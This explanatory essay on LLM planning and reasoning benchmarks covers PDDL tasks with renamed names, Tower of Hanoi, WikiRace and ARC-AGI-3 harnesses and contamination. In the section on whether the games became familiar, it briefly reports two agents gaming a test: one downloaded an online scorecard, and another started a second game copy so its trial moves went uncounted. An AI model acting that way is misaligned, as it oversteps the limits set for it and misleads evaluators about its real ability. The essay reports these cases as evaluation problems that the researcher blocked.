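Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. It then had one attempt to write a complete plan, without tools. The experiment therefore tested the models that drive agents, but without the feedback an agent gets after each step. A checking program called VAL executed every plan and rejected any that broke a precondition or missed the goal.

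For comparison, three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 of the 360 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which both won tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings and ran the models again. Each model's retention ratio is its score after renaming divided by its original score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is $231/245 \approx 0.94$.

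| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

These results overturn the old finding for the strongest models. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three fewer tasks than the best conventional planner. Models also improved quickly. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved no renamed tasks, while GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did better because OpenAI trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning.

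Gemini 2.5 Pro depended less on familiar names than GPT-5 did, so its retention was higher, but it solved fewer tasks under both sets of names. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Some scores rose with random names. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 31 tasks to 41 in the Spanner domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained four tasks in Transport. Chance could account for some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-5's loss of 53 or DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64.

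Familiar names still help. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. We would expect this from a solver that can work from the rules but does so more easily when the names are meaningful.

### When a model recognises the disguise

Random names leave a problem's structure intact. If an agent moves around a grid and can push objects but not pull them, the problem is recognisably Sokoban whatever its parts are called. The Gemini models' reasoning is visible, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the original problems. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

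This allows a more precise test of recall. Gemini could still use what it remembered about a domain it recognised, but in a domain it did not recognise, it could not recall a method by the domain's name. If its success depended on remembering methods for particular domains, its score should have held up in the domains it recognised and dropped sharply in the others.

Adding up the published results shows no such difference. The number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones, a loss of seven in each group. The table shows the same split for three other models.

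| Model | Domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Domains it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (0.93) | 141 → 134 (0.95) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (0.87) | 128 → 112 (0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (0.59) | 132 → 109 (0.83) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 (0.24) | 107 → 81 (0.76) |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is strong evidence against the simplest recall explanation, in which a familiar name or a recognised domain triggers a stored method. It isn't conclusive, because a model might recognise a domain without writing that down.

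GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's scores fell much more in the domains that Gemini recognised. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 went from 19 solved tasks to three. These models may have depended on the names to recall what they knew about famous puzzles. But the groups also differ in difficulty. Floortile and Sokoban are hard puzzles, while Childsnack and Spanner mostly require repeating the same few actions. Meaningless names would probably cause a model to make more mistakes on the hard puzzles even if it recalled nothing about them.

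A sceptic can still defend a broader version of adaptive navigation. Every task was in PDDL, a format with decades of published examples, and a model could have learned general methods for PDDL problems without knowing the domain. Gemini's reasoning also included standard methods for particular domains. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, a well-known strategy that works whatever the names are. Developers may also have trained their models on renamed problems, since Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning methods could therefore have come from any of these sources, even though the experiment shows that it doesn't need familiar names.

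### Why a later study found a larger drop

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a much larger effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them. The retention ratio was therefore 0.59, the same as DeepSeek-R1's.

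In this recent study, the researchers tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that predates the long reasoning of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, about 3% of the reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro could write. Their tasks were much smaller too, with at most eight blocks and shortest plans of at most ten steps. Qwen failed because it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold; it never refused to answer. A model with more room to reason could have checked each action against the rules before answering.

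The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the difference between 67.5% and 40.0% is 11 of 40 tasks. In another part of the study, the same model solved 30% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of a set of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The researchers generated those two sets separately, so the step-by-step renaming of identical tasks is the better test, but they had no explanation for the different pattern. They did not extend their conclusions to the leading closed models.

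Together, the two studies suggest that dependence on names varies greatly between models and has shrunk as models have become better at reasoning. Qwen's 40% is therefore a poor measure of what agents can do in late 2026.

### Changing a rule instead of a name

Renaming leaves the underlying problem unchanged. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the familiar names and changes the problem itself by adding a one-sentence constraint.

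In the three-block problem, such a constraint might require the arm to move a next whenever it moves c. An agent that follows the standard plan will break this rule, because that plan moves b after c. The arm now has to unstack c and put it down, pick up a and put it on the table, and then build the tower, which lengthens the shortest plan from six actions to eight.

The researchers wrote constraints by hand for 100 Blocksworld tasks and 100 tasks in CoinCollector, a game about finding a coin in a house. Some constraints changed the starting state or the goal, while others ruled out certain actions or arrangements. A few made the task impossible, so the correct answer was that no plan existed.

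A single sentence often cut success by half. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, lost around 30%. That is much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro lost when every name changed, although the two studies used different models and tasks. We would expect such losses from agents that know a standard procedure and have trouble departing from it.

Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which the model only translated the problem into PDDL or another formal language, and a conventional solver found the plan. In Blocksworld, this method still worked well when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense, while models that planned directly did far worse. When the researchers combined nonsense names with a constraint that altered the familiar rules, the translation method's success rate fell by two thirds or more for all four models in that test.

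The poor results Huang's team found for direct planning under nonsense names seem to contradict the findings of Corrêa and colleagues. However, Huang's team tested different models and described the problems in ordinary language, which leaves more room for misreading when many of the words are nonsense.

It is also hard to tell how much of the loss was due to unfamiliarity. A new constraint can make a plan longer, require the solver to track an extra fact, or make the task unsolvable. The study had no human participants to show how much harder the altered tasks were. A fairer comparison would match each altered task with an ordinary one of equal difficulty.

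### Long problems and unfamiliar ones

A long solution can also make an agent fail on a problem it knows well. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The method is a standard exercise in programming courses.

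*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, tested whether reasoning models could write out every move needed to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, but at around eight disks the models' success rate fell to almost zero. As the puzzles neared this size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The paper concludes that such models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

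*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Alex Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, argued that Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment had measured whether models would write out a long list of moves rather than how well they reasoned. Some models had stopped partway through, explaining that they wanted "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

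The Apple team removed the impossible puzzles and the longest towers in a revised version of its paper, and defended the rest. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, well above the number at which the models' performance collapsed. The models also made errors rather than just stopping early, typically making their first illegal or wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle after about 40 of the 255 moves.

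A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain this pattern. If a model averaged one mistake every 40 moves regardless of the puzzle's size, it would finish the five-disk puzzle with probability $(39/40)^{31} \approx 0.46$, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished it almost every time. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew. One possible reason is that complete solutions for small towers are common in training data, so the model could reproduce them without working them out.

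Neither side's evidence settles whether the models reasoned generally. Lawsen's programs show that the models knew the method, but the Tower of Hanoi program is so common that they could have written it from memory. The failures with eight disks show that the models could not reliably carry out a known method over hundreds of moves, which is a different weakness from being unable to solve an unfamiliar problem.

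The river puzzles look more relevant, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on one that takes only 11 moves. Three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen fewer examples of river puzzles, at least of the larger ones. But the version with three pairs closely resembles the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, one of the oldest examples in AI. Another explanation follows from Lawsen's point about puzzle difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so even a long solution requires little search. A river puzzle requires more looking ahead, so a model that is bad at search would fail on it even if the puzzle were familiar.

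The length results no longer hold as a general limit for newer models. Corrêa and colleagues found that these models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for Miconic, the lift domain. That plan shows that a reasoning model can write more than a thousand consecutive steps without an error. It doesn't prove that GPT-5 could move ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi, because Miconic is more forgiving.

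### Acting one step at a time

An agent normally sees the result of each action, so having it write a complete solution in advance is an odd test. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, therefore let models play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A program tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after each move. This removed the need to write long answers and most of the need to remember the state.

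Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves, even though they could see their full history. The researchers suggest that asking for a complete solution may have helped because the models could recall it as a single sequence.

This fits the navigation account, but the evidence is limited. The team ran each puzzle once, used at most eight disks, and gave the step-by-step version only to models without extended reasoning. The result is not a reliable description of agents at the end of 2026.

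Göbel and colleagues found a small benefit from acting step by step in Blocksworld. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 67% of the tasks when it could see the result of each action and start again, compared with 64% when it wrote complete plans. Acting step by step used nearly six times as many tokens per solution. With this method, the model also abandoned six tasks as unsolvable, although it had found valid plans for four of them when writing complete plans.

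The researchers blame the simulator's feedback, which showed whether an action was legal and what the blocks looked like afterwards, but not whether the model was getting closer to the goal. A failing software test is more useful to a coding agent because it points to a specific problem. If the researchers are right, a model that does well at coding could look much less capable when it has to judge its own progress.

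### Getting lost on Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of judgement in a domain familiar to every large model. The agent has to get from one Wikipedia page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari", by following links in at most 30 steps. At each step it sees the pages it has visited and up to 50 links. The researchers chose the links closest to the target, so one that shortened the route was always available, but they did not tell the agent which one it was.

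Models won far less often when the pages were farther apart. Gemini 3, the best model, won 95% of games when the shortest route was three or four links, 66% when it was five or six, and 23% when it was seven or eight. GPT-5 won 15% of the hardest games and Claude Opus 4.5 won 18%.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason models lose. The researchers separately asked models whether one page linked to another. Llama 3 70B, an older model without special training in reasoning, answered about as well as Gemini 3 but won only 7% of the hardest games. Knowing which topics are connected was necessary but not enough to find a route.

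The models usually began sensibly by moving from a narrow topic to a broad page with many links, but they struggled when this didn't work. Gemini 3 revisited at least one page in 86% of the hardest games. It won only a tenth of those games, but all of the rest. In the games the researchers read closely, the models nearly always noticed that they were in a loop, but often kept alternating between the same pages until they ran out of steps.

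Losing may partly explain the loops, since an agent that is losing plays all 30 steps and has more chances to revisit a page. Still, an agent that notices a loop and stays in it has a problem with re-planning. The study has no human results for the hard games, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. On an easier set of games, the three leading models won every time and took more direct routes than human players, who won 98.5% of their games.

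These failures count against a strong claim of general-purpose reasoning, but they don't fit adaptive navigation well either. Wikipedia is a very familiar domain, and a good navigator should drop a method that isn't working and try another. In early 2026, the models tested here often couldn't do this, so a low score on a long task may reflect poor re-planning even when the agent knows the domain well.

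## Can agents work out the rules of a world they have never seen?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The planning experiments gave models every rule in advance, but these games don't explain their rules, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The best models scored under 1% when the games came out. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 97%, so the strongest agents can evidently work out the rules of at least some worlds without being told them. The dispute is now about where this ability comes from. Better models, better harnesses and practice on similar games could each account for part of the rise.

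### How the games work

Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, and some games also have an undo key or let the player click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models learn from the official briefing only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to reply. In one game, cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the top left corner.

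Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy enough that random presses occasionally solve it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solvers combined.

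ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 private for a competition. Both sets mostly use different mechanics from the public games, so someone who had mastered every public game would still have to discover the rules of the others.

ARC Prize also paid members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard. A typical person often fails to finish a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Its results for the public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%.

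### Scoring an agent by its actions

The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needed. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but the paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score.

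Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 10, 20, 20, 40 and 50 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 20, 40 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 1 and 0, so the weighted average is $(1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4 + 0)/15 \approx 0.52$. The first term in the formula limits the score to the weighted share of levels finished, here $10/15 \approx 0.67$. The average is below that limit, so the agent scores 52% for the game. Its overall score is the average across all games.

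The choice of $h_l$ drew most of the criticism. At launch it was the second-best result among about ten players, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines were not on the same scale. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed the level, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point. *momom2's Shortform* objects that such rules "guarantee high human scores" and leave almost no room to measure better-than-human play. The Decoder's complaint is fair, because OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. An agent that scores 100% has therefore matched a competent player rather than an average one.

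Squaring also lowers the scores of slow agents, since one that needs ten times as many actions as a person would get only 1% for the level. But this can't explain the scores below 1% at launch, because official tests stop an agent at five times the human baseline. Any level it finishes is therefore worth at least $(1/5)^2 = 4\%$, and an agent that finished every level would score at least 4% overall. Models that scored below 1% were failing to finish most levels within the limit.

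### Mistaking new games for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts at the public games by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to find out why models did so badly. These two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

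Most often, a model identified what an action did but did not work out how to use it to solve the game. In the paint game cd82, Opus had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth step, and another that dipped or poured the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container, dip it and copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook new games for ones they knew, explaining unfamiliar mechanics as Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear a wall of bricks. It based its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and used its actions on moves that made sense only in Breakout.

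A model could also win a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus tried to fill each target by clicking on it and never recovered from this mistake.

The navigator account predicts the confusion with Breakout and Tetris almost exactly, and the navigator at the panel made the same kind of mistake. People surely compare new games with old ones too, and doing so is not itself a mistake. The models went wrong later, in deciding whether to keep the comparison. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described how objects mirrored each other's movement, but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger,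 Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn.

We don't know how common each failure was, because ARC Prize gives examples rather than counts and did not record what human players were thinking. It also had to run GPT-5.5 in a special mode that encouraged it to describe its interpretation of the game, which may have produced more comparisons than usual. Some of the failures may also have been due to memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness had discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. A model that has to interpret the game afresh each turn is likely to keep coming up with new theories.

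### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how leading models scored over the year. The figures come from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's analysis of the replays, *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% |
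| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 2 September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 2 September | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100% |

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model's only memory is the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for its model. *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, but its score for GPT-6 matches the one from the provider adapter, so the later scores near 100% probably come from similar setups.

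Low scores on this scale are weak evidence about whether a model understood anything. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, the winning entry scored 12.6% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and then searched for a winning combination. The contest differed from the present test, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is not clearly better than what an informed search could score.

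Many other models still score near the bottom of the scale. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 82% of the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored only 2.6% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78% of the puzzles and scored 5.8% on the games. Both models are good at working out a rule from finished examples. In the games, they also have to produce the examples by acting, remember them and guess the goal. So only the few strongest models of late 2026 can discover unfamiliar rules, and almost none could six months earlier.

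### The rules Astra wrote down

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to score close to 100%, and its notes give some idea of how it plays. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. In s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote down this plan:

```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. Another note listed the cell to click for each operation, such as "rotate". In the game wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing.

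ARC Prize also let Astra write and run programs, using an outside team's harness called PRO-LONG. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It then wrote a second program for the rules of combat and a third to model the moving patrols. A fourth, `sync_state.py`, compared the predictions of Astra's model with what appeared on the screen.

Astra described the game's state and rules, used them to plan, and checked its predictions, which is very close to the general reasoner's procedure. The models from the spring had also noticed local effects, but they often failed to combine them into rules they could use to choose their next move. A navigator could also keep good notes, but none of the methods it remembered would contain the rules of a game that was new to it. However, s5i5, wa30 and tu93 are all public games, so Astra may have seen them in training,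 which weakens this evidence.

With the provider adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that strong models either fail to understand a game or understand it and play about as efficiently as people. It had expected agents to need more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

An agent could play efficiently because it knew the game from training or because it planned each experiment carefully. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the best first attempt by a person from the shortest solution by someone who already knows the game, and attributes the difference to exploration. Either prior knowledge or careful planning would save those exploratory actions, and people waste many moves because they find it tedious to plan every one. The score counts only actions, so Astra could think for any length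 of time before each move without a penalty. It also cost about $340 per semi-private game with the adapter, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt.

### How much does the harness contribute?

Astra's two scores on the semi-private games differ by 37 percentage points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness. Whether that is right depends on what the harness gave the model.

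In a July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed two settings. The first, retained reasoning, let the model keep its private reasoning from earlier turns, which the official harness had discarded. The second, compaction, summarised the model's earlier history when the record of the game grew too long, whereas the official harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Together, the changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

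Neither setting tells a model anything about the games. Everything it remembers is something it saw or thought while playing. A person who forgot each theory a moment after forming it would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that this person couldn't reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and are available to every customer. He ruled out harnesses that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format". (The claim in the headline compares OpenAI's score on public games with Anthropic's on semi-private ones, so it does not show which model was better.)

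Astra's results suggest that remembering what happened in the game matters more than extra reasoning. When ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting it presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so most of the adapter's gain must have come from a better record of the game.

Memory cannot explain the difference between Astra and its predecessor, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9% score. A commenter in kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, a discussion of the release, quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would score around 30% with the same kind of harness, and complained that OpenAI's chart showed the older model at 7.8%. The chart did make Astra's advance look larger than it was, but an increase from about 30% to 99.9% with similar memory is still very large. The increase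 on the official minimal harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was also large.

ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Deciding what to write down is part of building a world model, and the standard score suggests that Astra did this well enough for only some games.

### Harnesses that bring code and advice

Besides preserving memory, a harness can have an agent test its theory of the game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes its theory as a Python program. The agent tests the program by replaying every recorded action and comparing the predicted screens with the real ones, and the harness regularly reminds it to simplify the rules. With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 58% on the 25 public games and finished 15 of them, although it had scored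 0.43% on the semi-private set in ARC Prize's official test. The two tests used different games, and Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions per level.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov then removed parts of the harness to find out which ones mattered. All four versions could run code and keep files. The simplest only had to maintain a written description of the game. The other three successively added an executable model, prompts to simplify it, and the replay checks.

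The choice of model mattered more than most of these additions. The average score across the four versions was 34% for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and 73% for GPT-5.5 at the next setting up. With the model and effort fixed, the best and worst versions were only 5 to 14 points apart. The version with replay checks always scored highest, but sometimes by less than a point. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower when it had to write an executable model than when it could write a plain description. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort could finish all 183 public levels with the simplest version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

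This is good evidence that the stronger agents' reasoning did not come from the instructions to build, simplify and test a model. But these agents were still unreliable in mid-2026. In the game r11l, which all ten human players had finished, GPT-5.5 scored 5% with replay checks, leaving five levels unsolved, and 91% with the simplest version of the harness. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that one attempt. In a run he had to discard for technical reasons, the agent took 1,008 actions on a first level that people finished in 61.

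ARC Prize reports similar evidence from its own competition, where one winning team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools hurt performance and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, with PRO-LONG, which keeps a game's history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG scored similarly to both but used between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. If a searchable log does as well as a specialised design, the specialised parts may no longer add much.

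### When the harness knows the answer

The worry about harnesses made more sense in the spring. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and tried them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. The results were extremely uneven. The harness built by a team at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

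*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as proof that success on known games does not carry over to unknown ones. But tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the example shows only that a harness helped a great deal with one new game and not at all with another. The Duke team's harness let the model search its own history with code, so it probably helped wherever forgetting was the main obstacle.

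It can be hard to tell whether advice is general. The company Symbolica built a harness in which one agent delegates exploration and planning to several others, and its developers described it as not specific to ARC-AGI-3. Chollet replied in the discussion under lairv's *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that the prompts were "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific". Even a harness with memory and code could do badly without such tailoring. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an adapted version of the general-purpose harness OpenClaw at 5.2% on the public games in May, while the Duke team's entry from March scored 50.2%. The leaderboard does not list the models used, so different models may account for some of the gap.

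Other harnesses plainly supply the answers. ARC Prize released one that wins the public games by replaying human solutions, without any reasoning. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using the cheaper model Gemini 3.7 Flash that scored 96% after it received manuals written by GPT-5.6. Since GPT-5.6 had worked out the rules, the score is evidence only that Gemini can follow a manual.

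| What the harness provides | Does it add knowledge of the task? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past reasoning and a summary of its play | No | OpenAI's two settings, the provider adapter |
| Code, files and a searchable record | No, but human testers had none of these | PRO-LONG |
| Advice to model, test and simplify | It adds a method, but not the rules of any game | Rodionov's replay checks |
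| Strategies for this kind of game | Yes, for the format | Symbolica's prompts, on Chollet's reading |
| Manuals or recorded solutions | Yes, for the particular game | Bedi's agent, ARC Prize's replays |

By this test, Astra's 99.9% should be credited to Astra, because the adapter let it remember the game but didn't supply the rules. Astra had to learn those from playing or from its training.

### Did the games become familiar?

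*ARC-AGI-3* warned that the overfitting Chollet and colleagues suspected in the earlier ARC puzzles could recur if developers trained models on many similar games. Three companies' scores rose suspiciously soon after the games became public, from near zero to almost 100% within months, while models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 often stayed near the bottom. Developers also had plenty of training material, including 342 step-by-step recordings of human play.

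The public scores are therefore weak evidence. Rodionov removed the names of the games and the benchmark from everything his agents could see, but he accepts that a model might recognise a game from its appearance. In an early version of his harness, GPT-5.5 also apparently identified the game dc22 and downloaded an online scorecard or similar material. An older agent seems to have started a second copy of a game to try moves without having them counted. Rodionov discarded those results, cut off internet access and blocked second copies.

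GPT-5.4's success on the public games is hard to attribute to training on them. The model was already available when ARC Prize launched the full set, so it can't have been trained on those games, except any that ARC Prize had previewed since July 2025. With Rodionov's full harness and high effort settings, it finished 138 of the 183 levels and 12 whole games. It may have been trained on similar games, but its official score of 0.2% gives no sign that OpenAI had prepared it for this test. I think this result is the best available evidence that models could work out unfamiliar rules before the public games could have become familiar, given enough memory and a way to run code.

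The best evidence for the newest models comes from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize has never published. Developers agree not to keep any data from the tests, but limited leaks are possible, according to ARC Prize's testing policy, because the games have to pass through the developers' systems. The foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private games to detect overfitting, but it describes the public games as easier in *ARC-AGI-3* and as harder in the policy. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. The public games may have been easier for it, or it may have seen them before. The comparison can't detect overfitting once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

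According to a Stanford catalogue entry for *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Astra explored the semi-private games from scratch or went straight to the solution, which would be the clearest sign of whether it already knew them.

The most plausible rival explanation is still that the agents practiced on similar games, and no developer's account of its training rules this out. Such practice could teach an agent to look for a character it can move, watch for counters and locked doors, and expect each level to add a rule, which would make exploration much faster. But the agent would still have to find out which rules hold in each new game, and the semi-private games were supposed to share few mechanics with the public ones. An agent that finds out the rules in nearly all of 55 unpublished games is working them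 out, even if it has learned what kinds of rules to expect.

The games still have a narrow format. ARC Prize points out that their rules never involve chance and their goals are fixed, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Every game also lets the player restart a level after a mistake and shows when a level is complete, which is more help than an agent would get with most unfamiliar problems outside a test.

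## Do agents learn when the rules contradict what they expect?

A rule that contradicts an agent's training is a stronger test of general reasoning than a rule that is only new. When an agent meets an unlabelled button, it has no particular answer from training, so even an agent that only navigates familiar problems will probably press the button to see what happens. When a rule contradicts its training, the agent already has a wrong method for the task.

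Suppose a game set in an office rewards the player for stealing a colleague's lunch and gives nothing for hard work. An agent that navigates familiar problems will recognise an office and work hard. If no promotion comes, it will probably try another way of working hard. A general reasoner may well start with hard work too, because it is a sensible first guess. But after a few failures it should question the assumption that hard work is rewarded and try actions that would be absurd in a real office. An agent's response to failure is therefore much better evidence of how it reasons than its first move.

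### Arithmetic in base 9

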